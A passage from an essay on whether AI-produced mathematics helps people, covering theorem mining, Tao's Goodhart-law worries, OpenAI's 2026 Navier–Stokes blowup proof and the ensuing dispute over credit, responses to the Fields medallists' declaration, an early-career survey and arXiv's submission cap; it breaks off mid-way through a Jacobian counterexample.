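An eavesdropper can break this example at once by factoring 33. If the primes are hundreds of digits long, Alice can still multiply them almost instantly, but nobody knows how to factor the product in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. Rivest and colleagues could not prove that factoring is hard, but they pointed out that famous mathematicians, including Fermat and Legendre, had worked on it for three hundred years without finding a fast enough method. Earlier number theorists had therefore supplied both a theorem that made the method work and a long record of failure that suggested it was safe.

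RSA has since lost some of that safety. Its inventors estimated that factoring a 200-digit number would take 3.8 billion years with the best method they knew, but a team factored a 250-digit number in 2020, according to Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* In September 2026, Weis announced in *RSA-896* (2026) that he had factored a 270-digit number with Claude. Keys in common use have about 617 digits, and on 1 December the monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) still listed them as unbroken. The American standards agency plans to disallow RSA in 2035 because large quantum computers could factor such numbers quickly. Even if RSA then disappears, it will have protected people's payments and messages for decades.

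Hardy was wrong to think number theory would stay free of military uses. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, found an encryption method equivalent to RSA, and the agency kept his work secret until 1997. Hardy was less wrong about usefulness than people often suppose. He was writing about the near future, and RSA came 37 years later. He also acknowledged that physicists had found unforeseen uses for matrices and groups.

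RSA shows that research can turn out to be useful without aiming at a use. But it doesn't refute the objection's second premise, which requires only that *somebody's* purposes guided the choice of questions, because Fermat and Euler had the purpose of understanding whole numbers. The example supports the counter-view only if what holds for questions people chose out of curiosity also holds for questions a machine chose for its own reasons.

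### Other unexpected uses

Number theory is one of many such cases. In *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge*, Abraham Flexner (1939), the first director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, described a conversation with George Eastman, the founder of Kodak. Eastman considered the radio pioneer Guglielmo Marconi the most useful scientific worker in the world. Flexner instead credited James Clerk Maxwell, who worked out the theory of electromagnetic waves, and Heinrich Hertz, who detected them, and claimed that neither had thought about practical use. In mathematics, he cited non-Euclidean geometry, which Einstein needed for relativity, and group theory, which physicists use to explain the light that atoms emit.

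Some of Flexner's examples don't fully support his argument. He wrote that bacteriology would never have brought its benefits if the idea of use had permeated scientists' minds. Yet in the same essay he praised Louis Pasteur for working on diseased grapevines and beer-brewing, and Paul Ehrlich for pursuing a cure for syphilis. The founders of probability theory also had a practical purpose, which was to make gambling rational. By Flexner's account they failed, but insurers later built their business on the theory.

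He admitted that not everything finds a use and that the waste "looks prodigious", but he argued that all the waste in developing bacteriology was nothing compared with its benefits. But he picked bacteriology because it had succeeded. To judge the policy of letting people follow their curiosity, one would also have to count the subjects that never led to anything, which people rarely write about.

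In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics in the Natural Sciences*, the physicist Eugene Wigner (1960) puzzled over why advanced mathematical concepts, which mathematicians choose because they allow clever and beautiful arguments, so often describe nature. For example, in the 1920s Max Born noticed that Werner Heisenberg's rules for calculating with atoms were the rules for multiplying matrices, tables of numbers that mathematicians had studied long before. The resulting theory later gave the lowest energy of the helium atom to within one part in ten million, although Heisenberg's original rules did not apply to helium. Wigner compared physicists to a man with a bunch of keys who opens door after door with the first or second key he tries.

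If beauty in mathematics tends to lead to use, a machine with a sense of mathematical beauty might produce useful theorems even if nobody asked for them. But Wigner's essay is weak support for this hope. He couldn't explain the pattern, and he warned that nobody knows the limits of a law that rests only on observation. He had also observed only concepts that people had chosen, and he granted that physics uses only a fraction of mathematics.

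### Where mathematicians got their taste

Von Neumann (1947) had already offered part of an explanation in *The Mathematician*, arguing that much of the best mathematics began with the physical world. Geometry started as an empirical science. Johannes Kepler made early attempts at what became calculus to measure the volume of kegs, and Newton developed it together with mechanics. Once a subject exists, mathematicians choose their problems and judge their successes mainly by aesthetic standards. But the ideas they refine often come from experience, so it is less surprising that the refined versions fit experience too. This cannot be the whole explanation, because some useful concepts did not come from experience. Wigner's example is complex numbers.

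In a later remark, included in the University of St Andrews' *Quotations*, von Neumann put the usual delay between a mathematical discovery and its use at 30 to 100 years, sometimes more, and said that the whole system seemed to work "without any direction". He was describing a profession in which nobody gave orders but almost everybody had learned from the same tradition, so his remark doesn't necessarily support letting machines explore without direction. Mathematicians inherit problems from earlier mathematicians, and they have to explain their own work to students, who may not continue it if they see no point in it. Even Hardy fits this pattern, since he wrote that he first understood what mathematics really was from a textbook by Camille Jordan, which he read on the advice of an applied mathematician.

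Von Neumann warned that when a field drifts too far from its source, its style becomes increasingly elaborate, or "baroque", and the only cure he knew was to bring in fresh ideas from experience. He gave no examples, saying they would be too technical. In *Will Machines Have Good Mathematical Taste?*, Peter Woit, a longstanding critic of string theory, suggests that the warning describes that subject all too well. String theorists have worked for decades with little guidance from experiment, but they have also given geometers new and surprising ways to count curves, so a field that has lost touch with its source can still be useful to neighbouring fields.

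A language model trained on mathematicians' writing picks up some of this history, but a program like Minimo, which learns only from axioms and its own proofs, picks up almost none. The record of human curiosity is therefore reasonable evidence about machines that choose questions roughly as mathematicians do, but weak evidence about a machine in the third degree of direction, whose standards no mathematician would recognise. Such a machine's work might look baroque to people from the start, and then they could not use von Neumann's symptom to tell when it had begun to drift.

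When a person proves a theorem that nobody ever uses, they have usually at least enjoyed proving it. Hardy called his research the one great permanent happiness of his life. An unused theorem from a machine lacks even that benefit, so the useful theorems have to justify the cost of producing all of them.

### Theorem mining

In 2026 the mathematician Eduardo Sontag proposed a way to look for useful mathematical results. AI systems would continuously produce theorems, conjectures and counterexamples and put them in large searchable stores for people to consult as needed. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Sontag calls this "theorem mining", by analogy with cryptocurrency mining.

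One objection is that a machine good enough to fill such a store could answer questions as people asked them. Sontag replies that major advances depend on concepts that already exist. Einstein could use differential geometry because others had developed it, and nobody could have requested it without knowing what to ask for. RSA supports him only partly, because a modern system asked for a public-key method could probably find the proof of Euler's theorem, which takes about a page, along the way. The three centuries of failed attempts at factoring would be harder to supply on demand, although many machines trying at once might now provide something similar.

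In a follow-up essay, Sontag suggests that the stores should keep failed attempts too. Mathematicians rarely publish approaches that didn't work, so others spend weeks repeating them. If a theorem applies only to a restricted class of spaces, for instance, someone who wants to drop the restriction could look up earlier attempts and find the counterexample that ruled them out. But he thinks an archive of millions of correct statements and failed proofs would be almost useless to people unless they could see the ideas that organise it, and he expects mathematicians to become curators.

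One reader of the first essay worried that finding the false theorems would take longer than proving true ones the old way. Proof assistants can remove most of that work, provided the formal statements mean what people think they mean, but they don't help find the few true theorems that anybody wants.

### When checking pays

As with any undirected search, checking a mined theorem is worthwhile only if qV is greater than c, where q is the chance that the theorem is useful, V is its value if it is, and c is the value of the resources needed to check it. The following invented numbers show how much it matters to sort the results first.

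Suppose ten theorems in a collection of a million would be useful to someone, so q is 1 in 100,000. If a useful theorem is worth 5,000 hours of an expert's time (V) and checking any theorem takes one hour (c), then qV is 0.05 hours, far less than c. Experts would spend a million hours checking the whole collection and gain theorems worth 50,000 hours.

Now suppose that software sorts the theorems first. It keeps eight of the ten useful ones, and experts check only what it lets through.

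| Sorting | Theorems to check | Useful ones found | Hours gained | Net result in hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 10 | 50,000 | −950,000 |
| Lets through 1 useless theorem in 10 | about 100,000 | 8 | 40,000 | about −60,000 |
| Lets through 1 useless theorem in 1,000 | about 1,000 | 8 | 40,000 | about +39,000 |

The better filter raises the share of useful theorems among those that people check from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 126, which turns a huge loss into a profit before computing costs. If an expert's hour costs $100, that profit covers the computing only if producing and sorting the theorems costs less than about $3.90 each.

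More generally, let s be the share of useful results that the filter keeps and f the share of useless ones that it lets through. When useful results are rare, filtering pays roughly if

f < q × s × V / c.

With the numbers above, f has to be below 4%. If a machine's choice of problems changed so that useful results were ten times rarer, f would have to be below 0.4%. A filter can therefore compensate for a machine's strange choice of problems, but f has to fall in proportion as useful results become rarer. The filter can still miss many useful theorems. In the last row of the table, finding just one of the ten would be enough to justify the thousand hours of checking.

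Which useful theorems a filter misses depends on what its designers designed it to find. A theorem is useful to somebody for something, so a person has to supply the aim, as the designers of the program Fermat did with their lists. Suppose an eighteenth-century navy had searched such a store of theorems for help with navigation. A good filter would have rejected Euler's theorem, and the navy would have been right to ignore it.

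But the aim can be chosen after the machine starts work, and it can be changed later. If the navy had kept the rejected theorems, someone who wanted private electronic mail in 1977 could have searched the same collection with a different filter. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman did something similar with the mathematical literature, where earlier mathematicians had already done much of the filtering.

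## The 2026 dispute over AI companies solving famous problems

In 2026, people at AI companies used their systems to work on the most famous open problems in mathematics. Many mathematicians objected, fearing that getting the answers this way would do their field more harm than good. These cases belong to the first degree of direction, but the people who set the problems worked for companies with aims of their own.

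### Why solved problems used to be a good measure

Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, described the danger shortly before the dispute broke out. In his essay *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (18 August 2026), which shares its title with Sontag's, he asks readers to suppose that AI will soon manage a reasonable share of research tasks, and then to say what they want from mathematical research.

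His own partial list of mathematicians' aims has seven items: to solve problems, develop theories and techniques, understand the world, sustain a community, train successors who will guide the subject, add to a shared body of knowledge, and create things of lasting beauty. In the past, progress on one aim usually brought progress on the others. For example, solving a hard problem often required inventing a technique. Other researchers took it up, taught it to students and wrote textbooks about it, and sometimes someone found a use for it.

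Tao expects these aims to diverge because of Goodhart's law, which began as the economist Charles Goodhart's observation about monetary policy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern phrased it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Suppose a mathematician spends five years solving a problem and trains two students in the methods she develops. The number of solved problems goes up by one, which is a fair sign of these other benefits. If a machine solves the same problem over a weekend, the number also goes up by one, but nobody has trained any students, and there may be no method that anyone else can use.

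He gives two reasons why AI is especially likely to have this effect. One is that generative AI is built to produce output that looks satisfactory, so it is good at finding gaps between a measure and what people meant to measure. The other is that AI companies have a financial interest in achievements they can demonstrate and quote. The first reason is weak for correctness, because a proof assistant rejects a proof that only looks right, but it still applies to clarity and depth, which no program can certify. The second reason would hold even if AI systems had no flaws.

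### From solving a problem to absorbing the solution

Tao works through one aim, problem solving, in detail. He writes down a simple goal, asks what would go wrong if people pursued it as hard as they could, and adds a requirement to fix it. He ends up with five versions:

1. Solve as many open problems as possible.
2. Also verify that the solutions are correct.
3. Also make sure that other mathematicians can understand them.
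4. Also have the field digest and accept them.
5. Also work them into the definitive theory of the subject.

The first version encourages wrong answers, and mathematicians with public email addresses already receive a steady stream of supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis. Proof assistants help with the second, but a machine can produce a verified proof that nobody understands, not even the people who prompted it. By August, websites such as the Erdős problems database, which collects questions posed by Paul Erdős, held dozens of AI-generated submissions. For a substantial number, no expert had volunteered to check the proof and vouch for it. Some submitters said they were not qualified to do so themselves.

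The third version calls for good writing. Tao finds that AI-written proofs have nearly flawless grammar but often give too much space to trivial steps and too little to new ones. He expects them to improve, but he thinks a proof can also be too smooth. When a human author has struggled with a step, the text usually shows it, perhaps in an apology or an unusually careful lemma, and readers learn where to slow down. As a young man, Tao covered a page of a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes, and he learned how Bourgain thought by working through such papers. This is limited evidence, since few readers have Tao's ability or persistence. Few people could understand Thurston's early papers on foliations either, and mathematicians left that field.

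Authors and their tools cannot achieve the last two goals alone, because other people have to do much of the work. Referees usually work unpaid and with little credit. Later, somebody has to restate the result in its natural generality, replace its first proof with a better one, connect it to neighbouring results and teach it to students. Tao considers this the slowest and most valuable stage. Many applications become possible only afterwards, and AI models learned their mathematics from what this stage produced.

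He therefore wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for explaining, refereeing and consolidating. His rule of thumb is that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, even if a proof assistant has verified the proof. This would keep some true and useful theorems out of the journals, but they could still be recorded in a registry of formal proofs, which is on Tao's list of new projects.

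### When proofs arrive faster than people can digest them

Tao predicts that, unless policies and habits change, AI will produce proofs faster than people can verify them, explain them, referee them or fit them into a theory. He calls this "proof indigestion". An example with hypothetical numbers shows when it would be harmful.

Suppose a small field produces 20 proofs a year and its members digest all of them. AI then raises production to 200 a year. It also helps members read and explain proofs, so they now digest 40. The last row of the table shows what happens if three quarters of the members then leave.

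| Situation | Proofs produced per year | Proofs digested per year | Added to the backlog per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| With AI, and nobody leaves | 200 | 40 | 160 |
| With AI, after three quarters of the people leave | 200 | 10 | 190 |

After five years, the second situation has a backlog of 800 proofs, which would take 20 years to clear even if no more arrived. The backlog is not a loss in itself, because people are digesting twice as many proofs as before and have more to choose from, although they may choose badly. In the last situation, the field has ten times as many new proofs as it used to, but people digest only half as many as before. Counting only the proofs produced would not distinguish these two situations.

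The danger therefore depends less on how many proofs machines produce than on how many people can still understand them. People mostly learn to do this by working on problems. Someone who has spent years on a question can often quickly see what is new in an answer to it, and fewer people will have that experience if machines answer most questions before anyone has worked on them for long.

### What First Proof measured

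Tao relies on First Proof, a series of tests whose first batch appeared in February, for evidence of what AI can do. He distrusts most other evidence because companies announce successes but not failures, and seldom disclose how many attempts a system made or how much people helped. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the first batch as an informal experiment. The team published ten problems, let anyone work on them for a week, and did not grade the solutions. For the second batch, the team itself ran and graded the systems.

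*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) reports a test of ChatGPT-5.5 Pro and three harnesses, which are programs that organise the work of AI models, on ten mathematical problems. Working mathematicians contributed the problems, which they had solved without putting the solutions online. Experts refereed the answers for correctness and clarity. At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems, meaning that a referee judged its solution essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. Computing cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

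*From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that seven out of ten is a combined total, not the score of any one system. If one system solved problems 1 to 4 and another solved problems 4 to 7, together they would cover seven problems although each had solved only four. By October, however, single systems had done at least that well on the ten new problems in the third batch. GPT-6 Astra solved seven and a system called ProofCouncil solved nine, with one attempt each and a 24-hour limit, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). The organisers had changed both the problems and the scoring, so the difference between the batches is not an exact measure of progress.

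These results support Tao's assumption about AI's abilities. First Proof also matters for the dispute that followed because its problems already had solutions. A company can show what its model can do on such problems without using up an open question that people are still working on, but it would get far less attention than by solving a problem with a million-dollar prize.

### What OpenAI proved about fluids

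On 8 September OpenAI announced that it had solved such a problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations. These equations describe how fluids move, and people use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. They treat a fluid as continuous and ignore its individual molecules. Mathematicians wanted to know whether, according to the equations, a flow that starts smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time, which they call a singularity or blowup. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

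The equations are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u − νΔu + ∇p = f and ∇ · u = 0.

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p is its pressure, ν is its viscosity (internal friction), and f is an external force. The first equation is Newton's second law, and the second means that the fluid cannot be compressed. The main theorem of OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* states that, for every positive viscosity, there is a smooth force that sets a fluid at rest in motion and makes its speed grow without limit as time approaches 1. The flow stays smooth until then, its kinetic energy stays bounded, and the force acts only in a limited region for a limited time.

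Any incompressible flow satisfies the first equation for *some* force, since one can define f as the left side. It is hard to find a flow whose speed grows without limit while f stays smooth, because enormous terms on the left side have to cancel almost exactly.

OpenAI's solution is a vortex that spirals inward as it shrinks. Let τ be the time left before the blowup. Ignoring small corrections, the radius and height of the vortex's core shrink in proportion to √τ, and its speed grows in proportion to 1/√τ. When τ falls from 1 to 1/10,000, the core becomes 100 times narrower and shorter, so its volume falls by a factor of a million, while its speed rises by a factor of 100. Kinetic energy is proportional to volume times speed squared, so it changes by a factor of

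10,000 / 1,000,000 = 1/100.

The energy in the core can therefore shrink to zero while the speed grows without limit. Waves around the core carry momentum in a way that cancels the part of f that would otherwise become infinite.

The official description of the problem lists four statements, and proving any one of them solves the problem. Statements A and B say that a flow with no outside force always stays smooth, in infinite space and in repeating space respectively. C and D say that some flow breaks down, and they allow a smooth outside force. OpenAI proved C and D. Statement A could still be true, because it concerns only flows without an outside force.

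Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* explains that many experts usually left out the force, assuming that it made no difference. OpenAI has therefore solved the problem as the institute wrote it, but not the version many experts had in mind. It is unclear whether the method could work without a force. However, OpenAI's agents also found a blowup without any outside force in the Euler equations, which describe fluids with no viscosity.

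### How a rumour started the race

On 1 September, OpenAI researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize Problems, so they decided to evaluate a new internal model on all the open ones. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a group of about 10,000 agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Formalising and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated the computing cost at several million dollars, more than the prize, which the company does not intend to claim.

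People directed the agents throughout. They assigned the different versions of the problem to separate groups of agents. When the Euler result arrived, they moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution to build on. They also used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

The rumour concerned Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who later obtained the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They had spent about a year on related problems, with help from several companies' models, and by 22 August had a Lean-checked proof of blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force. They wanted to make it readable before publishing. When word of it reached OpenAI, the pair felt they had to hurry, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million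 Millennium Prize Problems*. They released three papers twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster apologised for one of them and called it "AI slop".

Both teams relied heavily on ideas from two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, as Quanta Magazine reports. Starting with Martínez-Zoroa's doctoral dissertation in 2021, the two mathematicians learned to combine infinitely many well-behaved flows into one that breaks down. By 2023 they could do this for a version of the Euler equations, but only with a force that was not smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the Navier–Stokes problem, said he was thrilled by the solution and called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. Yet OpenAI does not mention either of them in the section of its paper on previous work.

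Some of the complaints that followed were about conduct. Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI's model had benefited from the drafts that he and Alpöge had put into Codex. He also alleged that OpenAI had offered him sole authorship of a paper on the result and wanted to exclude Alpöge, who works for a competitor. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that the company denied all the allegations. OpenAI said that nobody there had seen the pair's work before its release or looked up their data, and that it had offered a joint announcement recognising their priority. It also said that it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models, but thought this unlikely.

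Even if the complaints about conduct turn out to be mistaken, there is still reason to worry about what such races do to research. OpenAI itself says that a rumour prompted its effort, and Buckmaster and Alpöge, fearing they would be overtaken, published one paper in a form they were ashamed of. In a remark that the blogger Simon Willison (2026) reposted, Tao warned that if even a rumour can set off a huge AI effort to "flatten" a problem, researchers may stop sharing promising ideas, which would reverse centuries of open science.

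### The declaration

On 11 September, three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 Fields medallists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). Tao, one of the 25, acknowledged that they had consulted other mathematicians less widely than the organisers of the Leiden Declaration had, because they thought the matter too urgent. Five days later the declaration had more than 7,200 signatures.

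The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems in many fields. They argue that mathematicians used to measure their understanding by famous problems. A solution was a sure sign of new ideas, which others then spent years discussing and simplifying until, ideally, a textbook could present them to students. Solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding and insight, but AI companies use the problems as a benchmark and so pursue solutions without pursuing that understanding. The medallists warn that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster could "destroy fertile ground". They also object to rushed announcements that leave no time to isolate the new ideas or credit earlier work, and fear that mathematicians will stop passing ideas on to one another.

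They do not oppose AI in general, and say it could enhance and accelerate real mathematical study, but they think the outcome depends largely on who controls it. Their complaint, unlike the objection to AI-directed mathematics, is about whose purposes guide the choice of problems. If they are right, AI can leave mathematicians worse off even if it has no goals of its own.

The Navier–Stokes episode supports much of their case. OpenAI described its effort as an evaluation of a new model, so "benchmark" is a fair word for it, and it announced the result three days after the discovery. Their concern about attribution also applies, because OpenAI did not credit Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. But OpenAI gave other mathematicians much more to digest than a verdict. Its paper explains in physical terms why the vortex speeds up and what the surrounding waves do, and then gives a proof of more than 100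 pages.

OpenAI also said it did the work to inform the world about the pace of AI progress. Governments and others who must prepare for more capable AI benefit from knowing how capable it already is. But they did not need this particular problem to learn that, and many of them will never care whether a smooth force can make an ideal fluid blow up.

### Whether good problems can run out

On 3 September, five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao had also warned that an AI solution to an open problem could hold back a field. In a post that eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026) excerpts, he used Navier–Stokes as an example and imagined an AI system with enormous computing power solving the problem inside a company, out of public view. The problem would then have an answer, but it might no longer inspire further advances. He later wrote that people were mining the supply of good, fruitful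 problems in a "non-renewable fashion".

In a passage that Baker quotes, Tao says that in most of pure mathematics, people pose a problem because past attempts on such problems have led to new ideas, not because they desperately want the solution. An AI solution that arrives too early could stop further attempts, and he thinks the result could be "a net negative" for mathematics as a whole.

The history of the Navier–Stokes problem illustrates what he means. In 1934 Jean Leray tried and failed to show that smooth solutions always exist, but he introduced a more general kind of solution that mathematicians still study. Caffarelli, Kohn and Nirenberg later proved that any breakdown must occupy an extremely small set of places and times. Buckmaster and Vlad Vicol showed that some solutions of a general kind are not unique, so the same starting conditions can lead to different flows. None of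 them solved the problem, but mathematicians learned a good deal from each attempt. An answer from a machine in 1933 might have been much less useful than ninety years of failed attempts.

Baker gives a reason to doubt that the supply of problems will run out. He has dozens in his notebooks that public AI models cannot solve, and he says he could easily invent harder ones if the models solved those. But although there are infinitely many open questions, Tao is concerned about *fruitful* ones, and it can take decades of work to find out which those are. If machines solve a newly invented problem within a week, it will never receive the work that could show whether it was fruitful.

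A solved problem can also remain useful. OpenAI's theorem leaves open the version without a force, and people who want to work on that version now have a new construction to study. They know that a smooth force can cause a blowup, so they might look for a way to remove the force or for a proof that it can't be removed. How much they gain depends on how openly companies share their methods. OpenAI released its proof and a general description of how the agents worked, and it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge its prompts. It did not release the model, so other mathematicians cannot repeat the search.

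### Gowers on solving and understanding

Timothy Gowers won a Fields Medal too, but he did not sign the declaration. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, agrees that mathematics faces a crisis and that people learn from attempting problems they never solve. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. He wrote down the cubes and took the differences between neighbours, then the differences between those:

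0, 1, 8, 27, 64

1, 7, 19, 37

6, 12, 18

6, 6

He noticed that starting with nth powers always leads to the same number repeated, n × (n − 1) × … × 1. For cubes this is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. He did not prove Fermat's theorem, but when teachers later introduced him to differences and polynomials, he understood them much better because he had already played with them himself.

Gowers disagrees with the word "proxy". Some mathematicians solve problems mainly to understand things, while others seek understanding mainly because it helps them solve problems. Gowers counts himself in the second group. He thinks mathematics has benefited from having people all along this spectrum, and he does not want to tell many of them that their temperament is wrong. He discloses that he has contacts at OpenAI and free access to its models, and says the company has never paid him.

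He is right that only some mathematicians share the order of priorities that the medallists attributed to the whole profession. But this does not make AI solutions good news for problem solvers. People who love solving problems usually want to solve them themselves, so a machine solving one first may be a greater loss to them than to a colleague who only wanted to know why the theorem was true and might be content to read the machine's proof.

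### Nguyen on truths without understanding

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the medallists' objections will seem less convincing over time. His reply appears in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that what counts as understanding has changed repeatedly. Mathematicians accepted computer-assisted proofs and the classification of finite simple groups, which covers thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. They routinely use theorems whose proofs they have not digested. In Nguyen's view, machine-made theorems give them more such tools.

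He also says that understanding is, in some sense, a luxury. Finding longitude at sea used to take great skill, and there were large rewards for improving the method. Now satellite navigation does it for anyone, and nobody regrets the convenience. If machines with enough computing power can solve the most celebrated problems in mathematics, he would regard that as a discovery about the problems and look for new ones.

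This strong form of the counter-view works well for theorems that people want to use. Sailors wanted to know their position, so a device that measures it gives them everything they wanted. The argument fits the Navier–Stokes theorem poorly. Quanta Magazine notes that the singularity has no immediate practical consequences, because real fluids consist of molecules and the equations only approximate them. The theorem could therefore give people mostly understanding. If Tao is right about why mathematicians pose problems, the same is true of many other famous questions in pure mathematics, and a bare answer gives people only a small part of what they wanted.

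Nguyen's point about undigested theorems is stronger. When mathematicians rely on a result they have never checked, which has rarely caused trouble, they can usually find somebody who understands it and can tell them whether the method would work in a slightly different case. If nobody had understood the proof, they would have to ask the machine. That might be good enough if they keep their access to the machine and it explains things well.

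### Doğan on what the profession rewards

The other response that Proofs and Prompts published is by Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher at LMU Munich. He was dissatisfied with what the declaration left out. He sees no reason why anyone should have expected OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which are giant corporations with commercial objectives, to share the aims of mathematicians. He thinks that complaining that they don't makes the profession look naive, especially since Tao had spent years encouraging mathematicians to engage with AI. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier and later looked back on it with mixed feelings.

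Doğan agrees that mathematics is about understanding, but notes that universities judge young researchers by lists of publications, departments count papers and citations, and journals compete for results. He finds it strange to spend decades building institutions that reward output and then blame machines for producing it so efficiently. He thinks twenty-five Fields medallists wasted an opportunity to use their influence to demand a change in those rewards. He also questions whether AI will become extremely good at proving theorems without improving at the rest of mathematics.

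The criticism of the rewards is fair to the declaration, which says only that the profession will need to adapt in several ways. It is less fair to Tao, who had called in August for less emphasis on being first. A company's lack of interest in a field's aims does not excuse any damage the company does, just as a factory owner's lack of interest in fish does not excuse poisoning a river. Doğan is most persuasive on the remedy, because mathematicians cannot change OpenAI's objectives but do decide whom to hire.

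In *Mathematics of the Future* (2026), Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) propose that hiring committees rely more on talks, discussions, oral examinations, mentoring and joint work, and stop treating papers alone as decisive evidence of ability. These methods take more time and may favour people who speak confidently, but they make it harder for candidates to succeed with a proof they do not understand.

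### Evidence from young mathematicians

The best evidence of harm so far comes from early-career mathematicians, who have the most to lose. In *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (October 2026), Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff of MIT report a survey of 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. According to Romero's *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (2026), about 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had gone down over the previous couple of months, and 9% said it had gone up.

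Of those surveyed, 77% also felt less motivated to do mathematical research, while 10% felt more motivated. About three quarters expected it to become harder to get a permanent academic job. If AI solved a problem they were working on, 86 people would be very unhappy and six very happy. More than half disliked using AI for research, yet many paid for it themselves. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese-language article about the survey, reports that about 17% of them spent $200 a month on the most expensive ChatGPT subscription, often because they feared falling behind in the race to publish.

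The survey has serious limits. DeepTech reports that the researchers planned a small questionnaire within their own department, as the basis for a letter about problems with AI, but it spread to other universities. People who were upset about AI were probably more likely to answer it and pass it on, so the 70% may be too high for young mathematicians in general. The survey also asked only whether respondents' chance of staying had changed, so someone who went from 90% to 85% counts the same as someone who went from 90% to 10%, and neither has left.

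It is also hard to tell what respondents were reacting to. Almost all answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released its large batch of results, but many may have had the Navier–Stokes episode in mind. They might have felt much the same if AI had become equally capable without any company racing to solve famous problems. The survey therefore supports a general worry about AI in mathematics more than it supports the medallists' complaint about benchmarks. Romero reads the survey as a sign of a dying field, which goes well beyond what 268 volunteers can show. He concedes that students may become more optimistic once things settle.

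The answers about motivation are more informative than those about careers. People who predict they will leave may be wrong, but mathematics is already worth less to someone who has lost the wish to do it. That is a harm even if every AI theorem is useful. If many of these people do leave, the field will also have fewer members to digest what AI produces, as in the last row of the earlier table.

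### The cap on submissions

On 1 October, arXiv, the website where mathematicians and many other scientists post papers before publication, limited each submitter to two papers a month. In their announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, its staff called the cap a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions still rose to a then-record 42,152 in October, Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*.

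A limit of two papers affects only people who would otherwise post three or more, so it does little if the growth comes from many people posting one or two each. These totals also cover physics, computer science and other subjects, so they do not show how much of the growth is in mathematics. They are good evidence that AI is straining the volunteer moderators who sort papers, but this strain has little to do with famous problems. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is a single paper, and experts were eager to read it. Moderators have more trouble with thousands of minor papers, many of them from researchers whose careers depend on how much they publish.

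## What people gained from three AI results of 2026

Three AI results from the second half of 2026 differed widely in how much practical use, understanding and enjoyable work they gave people. Within days, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture gave mathematicians something new to understand. An attack on a signature scheme helped people who may never follow the mathematics. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis settled the most famous question in number theory, but so far people can read only part of the argument.

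### The Jacobian counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, concerns maps made from polynomials. One such map sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²), and you can reverse it by subtracting the square of the first number from the second. The map that sends x to x² is not reversible, because 3 and −3 both give 9. It isn't reversible even near 0, because 0.01 and −0.01 give the same output, as do pairs even closer to 0. According to the conjecture, if a polynomial map on the complex numbers is reversible near every point, then the whole map is reversible. Mathematicians test whether a map is reversible near every point with the Jacobian determinant, which they calculate from the map's derivatives. The map passes if the determinant equals the same nonzero number everywhere.

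Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago suggested the problem to Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. Alpöge gave it to the company's model Claude Fable, which worked on it during the football World Cup final. On 20 July he posted a map that sends (x, y, z) to three numbers:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

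2x − 3x²y − x³z

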